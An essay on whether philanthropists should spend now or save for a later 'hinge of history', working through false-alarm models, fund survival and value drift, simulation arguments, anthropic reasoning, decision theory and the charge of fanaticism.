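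Under this rule, a donor compares today's credence with the credences later donors are likely to have. A dollar has a 1% chance of being used at the hinge if spent this decade, and a one in a million chance if spent in a later decade. Waiting is better only if the money grows more than 10,000-fold in the meantime, which takes about 190 years at 5% a year and over 900 at 1%. Lewis acknowledged that how far his rule favours spending depends on how common such false alarms are and how reliably people can look after resources for long periods.

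MacAskill agreed that Lewis's conclusion would follow from those credences, but found it hard to imagine realistically having them. A donor would need to give this decade a 1% chance of being the hinge while being confident that the chance was far lower for each of the next 99 decades. MacAskill could imagine evidence that would make him highly confident he was living at the hinge. He thought that when today's credence is low, the possibility that people will one day have good reason for a much higher one should weigh heavily.

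If each of the next 99 decades has a one in a million chance of being the hinge, or most pivotal time, the chance that any of them is the hinge is only about one in 10,000. Few people who give this decade a 1% chance would put the total for later decades that low. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the hinge falls in one of those decades gives each an average of about 0.5%. If later people become even moderately good at recognising the hinge, they will put the chance that they are living in it close to zero in most decades and far above 1% in a few, and those few are the decades to save for.

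Lewis's rule can still work with less extreme figures, as long as today's credence is near the top of the range a donor expects. Someone might give a 10% chance that the development of advanced AI over the next 20 years is the hinge, and only a 2% chance that the hinge comes at any other time in the next 1,000 years. That donor has good reason to spend now, because they expect later donors to have little to wait for if those 20 years pass without the hinge. One reason to hold a view like this is MacAskill's remark in 2025 that investment in AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

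### How many false alarms a fund can survive

In 2019 MacAskill estimated how often ordinary times look pivotal. He supposed that people living at the pivotal time would certainly see signs of it, and that people in an ordinary century would have a 1% chance of seeing similar signs. The 1% figure would be about right if only one of the past 100 centuries had looked pivotal to people at the time. He thought it was conservative, since the beginnings of several major religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars might all have looked that way. Under these assumptions, seeing such signs multiplies the odds that the present is pivotal by 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000.

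Trammell doubted that people have always thought their own time was special. He suspected that for most of history they thought they were part of a stagnant or cyclical process that nobody could really change, and they were right. Another participant in the discussion gave examples of people who had made the opposite mistake of treating an unusual time as ordinary. Lucretius explained the inventiveness of Greece and Rome as a sign that the world was still young, and Newton seems to have thought that the many inventions of his day reflected an ordinary rate of progress in a species with a short past.

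A simple model shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose the hinge is equally likely to fall in any of the next 100 centuries. The hinge always sets off an alarm, and each ordinary century has a 1% chance of setting one off. Money does good only at the hinge, in proportion to the amount spent, and the fund changes only through spending. One donor spends half of the remaining money at every alarm. Another waits for stronger evidence, which never appears in an ordinary century and appears at the hinge in time to be used with probability q.

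In each ordinary century, the first donor has a 1% chance of spending half the fund on a false alarm, so 99.5% of it remains on average. If the hinge falls in the nth century, the donor has 0.995^(n−1) of the original fund left on average. Averaged over all 100 centuries, this is 79%. The donor spends half of that at the hinge, or 39% of the original fund. The donor who waits spends the whole fund at the hinge with probability q and otherwise spends nothing, so waiting is better if q is above 39%. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the number of centuries and the rate of false alarms.

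| Centuries in which the hinge could fall | Chance of an alarm in an ordinary century | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The last row has the same prior as MacAskill's calculation, so the first alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. A donor who spends half the fund at each alarm will face about 500 false alarms, on average, before the hinge arrives, and will have almost nothing left by then. Waiting for better evidence is then a much better rule, even if that evidence is unlikely to come in time. But the last row also assumes that money can last ten million years. If savings last only ten centuries, the hinge will probably come after they are gone, and saving will have achieved nothing. If the hinge comes within those ten centuries, the first row applies, and false alarms hardly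 matter.

Growth has a limited effect on the break-even point, because both donors earn the same return. It only gives more weight to cases where the hinge comes late. With 100 centuries and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the break-even point is 50% if the hinge comes in the first century and 30% if it comes in the last, so no rate of growth can move the average outside that range. The break-even point also changes little if the money spent on false alarms does some good. About 21% of the fund goes to false alarms before the hinge, and if that money does a tenth as much good as it would at the hinge, the break-even point rises by only two percentage points.

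Two other changes to the model help the donor who responds to alarms. If it takes four times as much money to do twice as much good, spending half the fund does well over half as much good as spending all of it, and the break-even point rises from 39% to 61%. The model also assumes that this donor keeps the other half even after stronger evidence arrives, which would be strange. If the donor spends it then, the break-even point rises from 39% to 65% under the original assumption about how much good the money does.

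When a fund is likely to meet no more than one false alarm, the result depends mostly on q, the chance that stronger evidence will come in time. That chance could be high for a danger that builds up over decades. It would be low if machines overtook humanity within days or weeks, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account. Training researchers and testing safety measures takes years, so a donor who waited for proof could reach the hinge with no time left to use the money.

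## The rival wager for saving

A donor who spends now because of a small chance that the present is the hinge gives up another gamble, which is to invest the money and spend it at a later hinge. Suppose a donor is sure that the hinge is either now or in exactly 200 years. A unit of money does 100 units of good at the hinge, 1 unit at any earlier time, and none afterwards. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the money would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Even with a 2% chance each year of losing all of it, the expected growth is about 300-fold.

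If now is the hinge, spending does 100 units of good and saving does none, so A is 100. If the hinge is 200 years away, spending does 1 unit and saving does about 30,000 in expectation, so B is about 30,000. The threshold credence is then 99.7%, so a donor who is 99% sure that now is the hinge should still save. Few donors could date a later hinge so precisely, but even a 1% chance that the savings will meet a later hinge in this way makes B about 300 and the threshold about 75%, and a donor with credence that high would hardly need a wager to justify spending.

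MacAskill accepts that donors may be able to pass on money for only about 1,000 years, but warns against being certain of this limit. A fund that lasted longer might come to own a significant share of the world's wealth, so even a very low chance of that could have great expected value. Someone who accepts the hinge wager at a credence of 0.1% cannot dismiss this argument just because it also relies on something improbable.

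Pascal's wager faces a similar difficulty. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, since they stand to gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if he does not. According to the many-gods objection, there might instead be a god who rewards a different religion and punishes Pascal's. The same reasoning supports following that god too, so it gives no grounds for choosing between the two religions. The potential loss from missing the hinge likewise gives donors a reason to spend in case the hinge is now and a reason to save in case it is later, so they have to compare the two wagers before deciding.

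Donors can make that comparison more easily than Pascal could. In his wager, any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a more probable god is no better a bet than a less probable one. For donors, the probabilities matter as long as the stakes of spending and saving are finite. Savers also don't have to choose a single date, because they can keep the same fund for a hinge in 50, 200 or 1,000 years.

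### Growth against loss

Money saved at 5% a year grows in expectation only if the yearly chance of losing it all is below about 4.8%. It could be lost to theft, to confiscation or to trustees who spend it on something else. In 2019 MacAskill argued that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year and should expect the yearly chance of loss to be lower than that.

Money may also buy less influence as the world gets richer. MacAskill calculates that if the fund's return is one percentage point higher than the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy will be seven times larger after 200 years. A donor whose influence depends on that share would therefore gain seven-fold from waiting instead of 17,000-fold, before allowing for any loss. The table shows both measures.

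| Yearly chance of total loss | Chance that the money lasts 200 years | Expected multiple of the money at 5% | Expected multiple of its share of the world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17,000 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300 | 0.13 |
| 11% | 1 in 13 billion | About one millionth | Less than one billionth |

At a 2% yearly chance of loss, the expected multiple of 300 comes from a 1.8% chance of having 17,000 times as much money after 200 years. The saver will probably end up with nothing, so saving is as much of a long shot as spending on a 1.8% credence in the hinge hypothesis. Saving is also less attractive if each extra dollar does less good than the last. If it takes four times as much money to do twice as much good, the expected good from saving is only 2.3 times that from spending the original sum at the same later date. At an 11% yearly chance of loss,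 saving for that long is hopeless on any of these measures.

### How long money keeps its purpose

One participant in the 2019 discussion doubted that the yearly risk could be as low as 2%, and cited evidence that people lose their altruistic commitments at 11% or 18% a year. Both figures come from Joey Savoie's informal survey of 38 people he had met during his first year in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Sixteen had been giving about half their income, or doing something equally demanding, and nine of them were still doing so five years later, which implies a yearly loss of 11%. Of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth, or the equivalent, eight were still doing so, which implies 18%.

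The survey is too small to give a reliable rate, and it counts people who became less committed along with those who gave up. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reports that about three-quarters of those who left the first group only moved down to the second. By that count, about two of the 16 gave up entirely, or less than 3% a year. Todd also checked a list of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014. Six years later about ten had dropped out, but only one of the 24 speakers had.

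Todd expects people to become less likely to leave the longer they stay. For the most committed, he suggests losses of 10% in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty, which would leave about 70% still involved after 30 years. These estimates assume that the movement survives. They also describe individuals, whereas a fund meant to last 200 years needs trustees who appoint successors with the same aims. Having successive trustees could protect the fund if one person's views change, but each new appointment could also shift its aims.

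Evidence about institutions is even thinner. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a 2020 essay, notes that its author knew of no detailed investigation of how often they fail. It quotes a "very tentative" estimate from Philip Trammell, who took a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years that had fairly well-defined values and were meant to last. He put their risk of value drift or expropriation at 0.5% a year. At that rate, a fund would have a 37% chance of lasting 200 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000.

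A critic of perpetual charities is much more pessimistic, because most of the countless temples, monasteries and waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) that people founded to last forever have failed. Trammell replies that these failures were not independent. If there is about a 0.5% chance each year that a conqueror will seize every waqf in a region, the chance that any of them will last 1,000 years is only 0.7%, whether there are ten or a billion. The loss of a billion waqfs could therefore be compatible with a fairly low yearly risk. This shared risk is also why donors who want to save for centuries should spread their money across several countries, as MacAskill suggests.

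An institution can also survive but lose its purpose. The Catholic Church has lasted, but it promotes quite different things today than it did in the eleventh century. The Ford Foundation pursues goals that Henry Ford did not share. MacAskill hoped that a fund with a clear charter, careful succession plans and a simply stated aim, such as doing the most good, would keep to its purpose better. The participant who had cited the 11% and 18% figures replied that many religious groups also had explicit creeds and succession plans, and that few institutions founded on definite values still held them a century later.

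*The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), a Vanderbilt Law Review article, provides firmer evidence that managers depart from donors' wishes. It reports that when a foundation's donor dies, the share of assets the foundation spends each year falls by about 7% and its overhead rises. Because the timing of a death is close to random, the article attributes these changes to the loss of the donor's supervision. It concludes that managers then run the foundation for their own comfort and security. A patient donor might welcome lower spending in ordinary years, but managers who want the foundation to survive also have a reason not to empty it at the hinge.

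The law can prevent growth even when the managers are loyal. Klausner's *When Time Isn't Money* (2003) describes Bill Gates's promise that his foundation would pay to distribute an AIDS vaccine around the world once one existed, even if that used up its $24 billion endowment. Meanwhile, the foundation was giving away about 5% a year, roughly the minimum under American law. A foundation that earns 5% and gives away 5% will be no larger in 200 years. A donor who wants the 17,000-fold growth needs a different legal arrangement.

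Doubt about the rate of loss weakens the case for saving less than it might seem. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that funds lose their purpose at 11% a year and a 10% chance that the rate is only 0.5%. The expected multiple after 200 years is still about 630, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of the lower rate. The saver can therefore rely on an unlikely hypothesis with very large stakes, just as the spender does.

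### When few others share the donor's aims

MacAskill had another reason to give weight to unlikely futures. He suggested that in 150 years, effective altruism and concern for the very long run might have disappeared. Money saved for the long-run future and passed on to like-minded people would then be almost the only funding for that cause. The first money spent on a neglected problem usually does the most good, so the savings could be extremely valuable.

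Suppose the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to how much others spend on the same cause. A donor thinks there is a 90% chance that others will be spending $1 billion a year and a 10% chance that they will be spending $1 million. An extra dollar would do 1,000 times as much good in the second case, so that case accounts for 99% of the dollar's expected value. The donor should therefore save mainly for the future in which nearly everyone else has lost interest in the cause.

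The plan requires a fund that can outlast the movement it came from, but the donor's own trustees may lose interest for the same reasons as everyone else. If the fund has a 37% chance of surviving whether or not the cause collapses, the calculation stands. If it has only a 1% chance of surviving when the cause collapses, the expected value of saving falls by more than 95%.

Carl Shulman accepted that a possible crash in altruistic funding was an important reason to save, but thought its cause mattered. Savings are most useful if the crash comes from a major foundation changing its priorities, which would leave the donor's fund untouched. They are much less useful after a nuclear war, which would probably destroy the fund too. For such disasters, Shulman suggested alternatives such as leaving messages for survivors in time capsules. To prepare for a collapse in the movement alone, a donor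 could buy a contract that pays out if it happens.

MacAskill had also imagined survivors rebuilding civilisation from a few million people, when even modest resources might have enormous influence. Shulman pointed out that a donor who saves for this scenario is betting that their money will matter more in a smaller, poorer world, even if the disaster destroys the same share of their savings as of everyone else's. He considered this a weaker reason to save than the risk that other donors will disappear.

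### What great wealth cannot buy

The largest expected returns from saving come from the small chance that a fund will survive a very long time and become enormously rich. Shulman objected that wealth cannot keep making up for ever smaller probabilities, because the value it can buy has a limit. A donor who owns 99% of everything gains little influence by raising that share to 99.9%. If a fund is already large enough to give humanity a 50% chance of its best possible future, more money can at most double that chance. Holding such a fund only so that it can grow is therefore a mistake if it is more likely than not to be lost before anyone spends it.

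This objection limits MacAskill's argument about lasting more than 1,000 years. A fund that starts with one ten-millionth of the world's wealth and grows one percentage point faster than the world economy would own 0.2% of the world's wealth after 1,000 years and all of it after about 1,600. If the fund has a 0.5% chance of being lost each year, the probability that it lasts 1,600 years is about 0.03%. Its expected share at that point is still about 3,000 times what it started with, so a very low chance of survival can have great expected value. After that, the fund has nothing left to acquire, but its probability of survival keeps halving about every 140 years. Waiting another 1,000 years would cut the expected share by more than 99%.

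A fund would probably reach some other limit much sooner. Shulman warned that a foundation with half the world's wealth would face new taxes, which implies that the chance of loss rises as a fund grows. Past rates of expropriation are therefore a poor guide to the risk. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* counts two nationwide expropriations in 23 major countries since 1900, after the communist revolutions in Russia and China. Weighted by the size of each country's stock market, that is about 0.05% a year. The essay doubles this to allow for governments that seize the assets of particular people. But a government that leaves ordinary investors alone might not do the same for a fund that owned a tenth of its economy. MacAskill accepted that larger sums face a greater risk of confiscation and do less good per dollar, which is why he made his 2% comparison for small donors.

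An earlier catastrophe or lock-in could also leave the fund with nothing to influence. At Shulman's illustrative rate of one in 1,000 a year, there is still an 82% chance that the future will be open after 200 years, so this risk weakens the wager for saving only slightly over that period. Using forecasts available in 2020, the same essay put the yearly chance that advanced AI would make today's money useless at between 0.1% and about 3%, either because humanity had died out or because AI had made everything so abundant that nobody needed money. A rate at the top of that range weakens the wager much more. If there is also a separate 2% yearly chance that the fund is lost, then at a 5% return its expected value after 200 years is only about 0.7 times the original sum.

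Even if the world stays open, each dollar may have less influence in a larger civilisation. Shulman thought that the number of people would matter more than almost anything else over very long periods. If settling other galaxies is about as likely to produce a lock-in as settling the solar system, but billions of times more people are alive by then, each unit of resources will have far less influence in the later period. MacAskill agreed that a smaller population generally makes a time more influential, but thought that knowledge could matter more than population size. If people choose no better than chance until they have computers the size of solar systems, they will have little influence before then, however few of them there are.

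### What later donors will know

Better knowledge could make saving worthwhile even if the money never grew. MacAskill's donor has a 60% chance of using money well, and the successor has an 80% chance. The donor should therefore pass the money on if it has more than a 75% chance of reaching the successor. If the money didn't grow and had a 2% chance of being lost each year, waiting up to about 14 years would be justified.

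This gain is small compared with two centuries of growth, but matters a lot over shorter periods. Over ten years, a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of loss together increase the expected amount by about a third, and the successor's better judgement adds about as much. Knowledge is worth even more if mistakes do harm. If a good decision does 1 unit of good and a bad one does 1 unit of harm, the donor's expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the successor's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, three times as much with the same money. MacAskill thinks people today may be so mistaken about morality that even their best-intended efforts do harm.

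The same method applies to opportunities that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose the best option today is worth 1 unit, and the best option a successor finds is equally likely to be worth 2 units or 0.5. The successor's expected value is 1.25, so the donor should pass the money on. If the chance of 2 units is only 10%, the expected value is 0.65 and the donor should spend now.

MacAskill expects later people to be better educated and to have more powerful tools, including AI, and more research to draw on. He thinks they may learn how synthetic biology and AI will develop, and how large a disaster civilisation could recover from. They may also work out how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value, which would help donors choose between the two wagers. He doesn't think this reasoning would lead people to save forever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits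 has less of the future left to influence.

Better-informed donors may still have worse opportunities, because others have already taken the best ones. Shulman thought that founding a field such as AI safety did far more good per person than making it 1% larger later. He gave smallpox eradication as a similar case in global health, where people now work on more crowded problems with lower returns. He found it quite plausible that, even without hindsight, 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on reducing long-run risks. If so, what people have learned since then has not made up for the neglected opportunities that were lost, and donors who save for another 60 years may find fewer left.

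Donors also have to decide whether they want their successors' values to change. In 2019 MacAskill imagined Victorians who could either act on their own values or leave money to people who understood the world better but wanted different things. Victorians who thought morality was just a matter of what they valued might spend the money themselves or set up a foundation to preserve Victorian values. Those who believed that people can discover moral truths would have more reason to trust later generations. If a fund's trustees abandoned its original aims after a century of argument, the two kinds of donor could disagree about whether the money had been lost.

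Some of the knowledge savers are waiting for will exist only if someone funds the research. MacAskill thought that if the most pivotal time is probably still to come, research in social science and moral and political philosophy might be unusually promising. A donor who funds such research is spending now, but part of the return is that later donors will know better how to use their savings.

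## Simulations, self-location and decision theory

The wagers for spending and for saving both assume that donors live in the real world and can affect people centuries from now. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) gives a reason to doubt this, especially for people who seem to live at the hinge of history. Later civilisations may run detailed computer simulations of the past whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated. Future researchers would probably simulate pivotal periods far more often than dull ones, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. Most people who seem to be at the hinge of history might therefore be in simulations of it.

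MacAskill thought the case for reducing existential risk was much weaker inside a simulation. A simulation probably has a short future, so there is less to protect. Extending it may not increase total experience, since the simulators would otherwise have used their computers to run another one. People inside may also be missing some crucial fact about how to act. He concluded that signs of a pivotal present should not greatly raise anyone's credence that the present is pivotal and the world is real, which is the claim that matters most for action.

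How much the appearance of a hinge should raise the chance that we live in a simulation depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, the commenter SoerenMind started with a 10% chance of living in a simulation, a 1% chance that people have come up with convincing but mistaken arguments for the hinge hypothesis, and a 0.1% chance that the hypothesis is true. If each of these would certainly make the present look like the hinge, and nothing else would, then seeing that it does multiplies all three chances by about nine, to 90% for a simulation, 9% for mistaken arguments and 0.9% for a real hinge.

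The 10% starting point is not extreme among philosophers who discuss the idea. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Nick Bostrom, the idea's best-known defender, has put the probability at around 20%. But another participant warned against counting the same evidence twice. People often take simulations seriously because they expect future civilisations to be interested in a period like ours, so someone whose 10% already reflects this should not raise that figure because the present looks interesting.

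On SoerenMind's figures, a real hinge is unlikely, but a donor should still spend rather than save. If the donor is in a short simulation, spending on long-run risks and saving for later centuries both achieve almost nothing, so that possibility has little effect on the choice. Among the remaining possibilities, a mistaken argument is ten times as likely as a real hinge, so the hinge hypothesis has a probability of about 9%. That is well above the threshold for spending in the earlier example, which was about 2%.

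MacAskill made a similar concession in the discussion, agreeing that someone with a very low credence in the hinge hypothesis might still act as though it were true, because if they are not at the hinge they are probably in a simulation, where their actions matter little. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) quotes Michael Vassar making the same point. Most people who think they are Napoleon are in mental institutions, but someone who thinks so should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, his actions matter a lot.

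MacAskill then described a case in which simulations would change what people should do. Suppose a person at the most influential time is 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as a person at the 20th most influential time, but the top time is not 1,000 times as influential as the 20th. The possibility of living at the 20th time then matters more relative to that of living at the top one. This could favour saving, since some of the 19 more influential times may still be to come.

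Another participant pointed out that the example needs a small correction, because what matters is the chance that a person is real. If the chance of being in a simulation rises 1,000-fold from 0.05% to 50%, the chance of being real only halves, and a time that is three times as influential would still matter more. The example works only if the chance of being real is 1,000 times lower at the top time. A top time ten times as influential as the 20th would then count for a hundredth as much, assuming the two possibilities seemed equally likely to begin with.

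### One real person and a thousand copies

Johannes Treutlein, who works on decision theory, replied that the example relies on a questionable combination of two assumptions, one about how people should estimate where they are and one about how they should choose.

MacAskill's base-rate argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which people treat themselves as random draws from the people in their world, and having more people does not make a world more likely. Under the self-indication assumption, a world with twice as many people in one's situation is twice as likely, other things being equal.

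Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Evidential decision theory judges it by how well a person should expect things to go, given that they choose it. The two usually agree, but they can differ when other people reason in exactly the same way as the person choosing. If a thousand exact copies of a donor face the same choice, the donor's decision to spend doesn't cause the copies to spend, but it is strong evidence that they will.

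Treutlein imagined two equally likely worlds, each with one real version of the person who has to choose. In the first world, that person lives at the most influential time and has 1,000 simulated copies, who cannot tell they are copies and whose choices have no effect. In the second, the person lives at the 20th most influential time and has no copies. To apply this to the hinge wager, suppose that a real donor in the first world would do A more good by spending than by saving, and a real donor in the second would do B more good by saving than by spending.

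Under self-sampling, each world keeps its 50% probability, but the donor is one of 1,001 indistinguishable people in the hinge world. The chance of being the real donor in the hinge world is therefore one in 2,002, while the chance of being the real donor in the other world is one in two. A causal decision theorist counts only what their own choice would cause, so they expect to gain A/2,002 from spending and B/2 from saving. They spend only if A is more than 1,001 times B.

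Under self-indication, the hinge world is 1,001 times as likely as the other world because it contains 1,001 times as many people in the donor's situation. This exactly offsets the low chance of being the real one in the hinge world. The donor is equally likely to be any of 1,002 people, two of whom are real, one in each world. A causal decision theorist now spends whenever A is larger than B.

Evidential decision theory gives the same answer under self-sampling for a different reason. Each world still has a probability of 50%. If the donor decides to spend, everyone in the same situation does too, including the real person in the hinge world, so it doesn't matter that the donor is probably one of the copies. The expected gain is A/2 from deciding to spend and B/2 from deciding to save.

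| How the donor estimates where they are | How the donor chooses | Spending is better if A is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Causal | 1,001 times B |
| Self-indication | Causal | B |
| Self-sampling | Evidential | B |
| Self-indication | Evidential | One 1,001st of B |

The last row counts the copies twice. They make the hinge world more probable, and they also multiply the good the donor expects from the choice, because each of the 1,001 people in that world treats the real person's success as a result of their own decision.

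The choice of method can outweigh everything else in the wager. With A at 100 and B at 2, self-sampling with causal decision theory raises the threshold credence from about 2% to about 95%. This credence is the probability the donor assigns to the hinge world before allowing for the possibility of being a copy.

### The plan a donor would make in advance

To see why Treutlein objected to the first combination, suppose the donor could make a plan before finding themselves in either world. The plan has to be the same for everyone in this situation, because none of them can tell which person they are. Planning to spend gains A if the hinge world is real, and planning to save gains B if the other world is real. Both worlds are equally likely, so the donor should plan to spend whenever A is larger than B. Someone who uses self-sampling and causal decision theory would agree with this plan beforehand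 but then refuse to spend unless A is more than 1,001 times B.

Treutlein added that this combination can probably be turned into a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. For example, before any copies exist, a bookmaker might offer the person a bet that wins $50 in the hinge world and loses $3 in the ordinary world. The worlds are equally likely, so the person accepts. Later, when the person can no longer tell whether they are a copy, the bookmaker offers a second bet. It wins the real person $2 in the ordinary world and loses them $100 in the hinge world, but doesn't affect the copies' money.

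Under self-sampling and causal decision theory, the second bet has an expected gain of $1 from the ordinary world and an expected loss of only about five cents from the hinge world, because the chance of being the real person there is so low. The person accepts again. In the hinge world they have now won $50 and lost $100, and in the ordinary world they have lost $3 and won $2, so they lose money either way. They learned nothing between the bets about which world they are in, since they knew all along that this moment would come in both.

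A causal decision theorist could reply that people should decide based on what they can affect now, even if they would earlier have wanted to commit themselves to a different choice. This reply is less convincing for a donor than for a gambler, because the donor wants the future to go well and does not particularly care about being the person who brings that about. If the donor expects a plan to produce the best future, the fact that they are probably one of the copies is a poor reason to abandon it, since the copies lose nothing by following it.

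The alternatives also have problems. Under self-indication, the donor should be 99.9% sure of living in the hinge world just because it contains more copies. This is the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, which Delaney worried about imitating. Evidential decision theory can imply that people should take an action merely because it is a sign of something good. If a gene caused both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, the theory would seem to imply that people should give up smoking to avoid bad news about their genes.

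A donor who keeps self-sampling and causal decision theory may still avoid the factor of 1,001. The calculation treats the donor as a random draw from people in the same situation, whereas MacAskill's base-rate argument used a draw from everyone who ever lives. Suppose both worlds also contain a trillion other people whose lives look nothing like the donor's. A random person is then about 1,001 times as likely to be in the donor's situation in the hinge world as in the other one, so being in that situation is strong evidence for the hinge world. The result is almost the same as under self-indication, and the donor should spend if A is larger than B. The penalty on the hinge therefore depends on the comparison group, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

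Simulated false alarms also differ from real ones when we judge plans instead of single choices. Suppose ten generations of real donors see equally strong signs of a hinge, but only one is actually at a hinge. If they all reason alike and spend, one generation gains A and the other nine each lose B, so the plan is worthwhile only if A is more than nine times B. This is the same threshold as in the ordinary wager at a credence of 10%. If the other nine are instead powerless simulated copies, their spending uses up nothing that a real donor could have saved, and the plan is worthwhile whenever A is positive.

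### How much influence real people have

Carl Shulman's reply to MacAskill also considered together everyone who appears to be in the same situation. Suppose the real people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future people, while simulators create 10^50 simulated lives like theirs, each with no effect on anyone else. Almost everyone who seems to be at the hinge is then in a simulation. But the simulated people together have only one ten-billionth as much influence as the real ones, so Shulman concluded that the real people's effects should still mainly determine the decision.

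The two methods give opposite results for Shulman's figures. When the donor compares plans, the hinge matters 100,000 times as much as the other period (10^60 against 10^55). Self-sampling over people in the same situation, combined with causal decision theory, divides each period's influence by the number of people who seem to live in it. That leaves 10^10 for the hinge and 10^13 for the other period, so the hinge matters only a thousandth as much. Shulman's example is therefore the kind of case MacAskill described, and it supports Shulman's conclusion only if donors choose for everyone in their position.

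Shulman accepted that the argument would fail if simulations were so numerous that they contained most of the value in history. In his example, that would take about 10^60 simulated lives, as many as the future people whom the real early people could influence. He later related this limit to the share of all resources ever used that goes into simulating people in positions like ours. A larger future does not remove the limit, because it gives early people more influence but also provides more computers to simulate them.

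### Helping people who may be in a simulation

Shulman's comparison leaves out how reliably people can exert influence. Trying to shape the next billion years may easily fail or do harm, whereas trying to relieve suffering nearby usually succeeds, even in a simulation. Brian Tomasik had already used this difference in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent future suffering. He argued that simulations greatly reduce the advantage of trying to influence the far future over helping people and animals now.

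Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two. Let N be the amount that an average civilisation on the verge of settling space goes on to create, nearly all of it in computers. Tomasik multiplies N by two factors, T and D. T is how much more it matters to affect a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, since digital minds may feel more intensely. D is a discount for how much harder the far future is to influence. Trying to influence the far future is worth N × T × D to someone on a real Earth and roughly nothing to someone in a simulation. Helping now is worth E in either case.

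The number of simulations depends on F, the fraction of all future experience that consists of detailed simulations of planets about to settle space. The chance of being on a real Earth is E/(E + NF). Multiplying this by the value of far-future work on a real Earth, and dividing by E, gives the advantage of far-future work over helping now:

T × D / (E/N + F).

If there are no simulations, F is zero and the advantage grows in proportion to N. If F is above zero, the advantage cannot exceed T × D / F, however large the future is. This is because a future a thousand times larger raises the stakes a thousandfold but also contains a thousand times as many simulated Earths, where help given now does good and work on the far future does not.

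Tomasik tentatively set T at 10,000, to allow for a small share of future minds with extremely intense experiences. He set D at one in 1,000, partly because people are much less sure which actions will improve the far future, and partly because later generations may undo the results. He set F at one in a million. With these figures, far-future work is still about 10 million times as valuable as helping now. If E/N is 10^-30 and there are no simulations, it is 10^31 times as valuable, so simulations reduce its advantage by a factor of 10^24.

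F is his most speculative estimate. He thought it could be close to 100% or below 10^-15, and one reader of the essay thought it should be much smaller than one in a million. With his values for T and D, far-future work would be ten times as valuable as helping now even if F were 100%. But if future experience is no more intense than ours (T = 1), helping now is better whenever F is more than one in 1,000.

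One objection is that simulations may last as long as real civilisations, so people in them would also have a far future to protect. Tomasik replied that short simulations need far fewer resources, so a civilisation could run many more of them, and that errors would make a long simulation drift from the history it was meant to reproduce. Some simulations may also model only one person, or a few people at a party, in detail and everyone else roughly. Tomasik leaves these out of F because helping people elsewhere would have little effect in them.

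Tomasik derived the same formula in two ways, first with self-sampling and causal decision theory, and then by treating a person's choice as determining what all their copies do. The methods agree because the formula compares two actions while holding the proportion of simulated copies fixed. In Treutlein's example, the number of copies differed between the two worlds, and the methods disagreed by a factor of 1,001.

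The two approaches give different results again when the donor is unsure whether simulations exist. Suppose there is a 99% chance that F is zero and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. With self-sampling and causal decision theory, the donor is almost certainly real, and far-future work keeps nearly all of its 10^31-fold advantage. If the donor chooses for all their copies, the 1% chance adds an enormous number of simulated Earths where help given now does good, and the advantage falls to about 10^9. Tomasik used this to answer people who say that any real chance of living outside a simulation makes the far future dominate. Their argument works only for donors who think of themselves as a single copy.

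In Treutlein's example, simulated copies don't weaken the case for acting on the hinge if a donor chooses for all their copies. But choosing this way also multiplies the value of helping people now, so a donor can't do it only when it favors the hinge wager.

How much this matters depends on the initial advantage of long-run work. In the earlier example with a credence of 0.1%, pandemic prevention was worth 100 units in expectation, malaria nets 10 and saving about 500. Suppose there are ten simulated Earths for every real one, whether or not now is the hinge, and the donor chooses for all of them. The nets do good on all 11 Earths, so they are worth 110 units. Pandemic prevention and saving do good only on the real one, so they are still worth 100 and 500. The nets therefore become better than pandemic prevention, but the comparison between spending on long-run risks and saving doesn't change.

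Pandemic prevention might also save lives within a few years, which would count in a simulation, while money saved for 200 years would probably never reach anyone there. If pandemic prevention does 5 units of this near-term good on each Earth, it overtakes saving once there are about 80 simulated Earths for every real one. But the nets become the best option at about 50 simulated Earths for every real one, and at 80 they are worth about 800 units.

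## Tiny probabilities and the charge of fanaticism

A donor who accepts the hinge wager at a credence of 0.1% spends money because of a hypothesis they think is 99.9% likely to be false. Critics call this kind of reasoning fanatical. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) sets out the exact meaning philosophers give the word. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite good, there is a larger finite good such that the tiny chance of getting it is better than the certainty of the smaller one. A fanatic would give up the certainty of saving a billion lives for a one in 10^100 chance of creating enough happy lives.

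Expected value reasoning leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because a large enough prize makes up for any probability, however small. But acting on a 0.1% chance doesn't make someone a fanatic, because they can still refuse to act on a chance of one in 10^100. The charge of fanaticism applies to the wager only if its probabilities are too small for a sensible person to act on.

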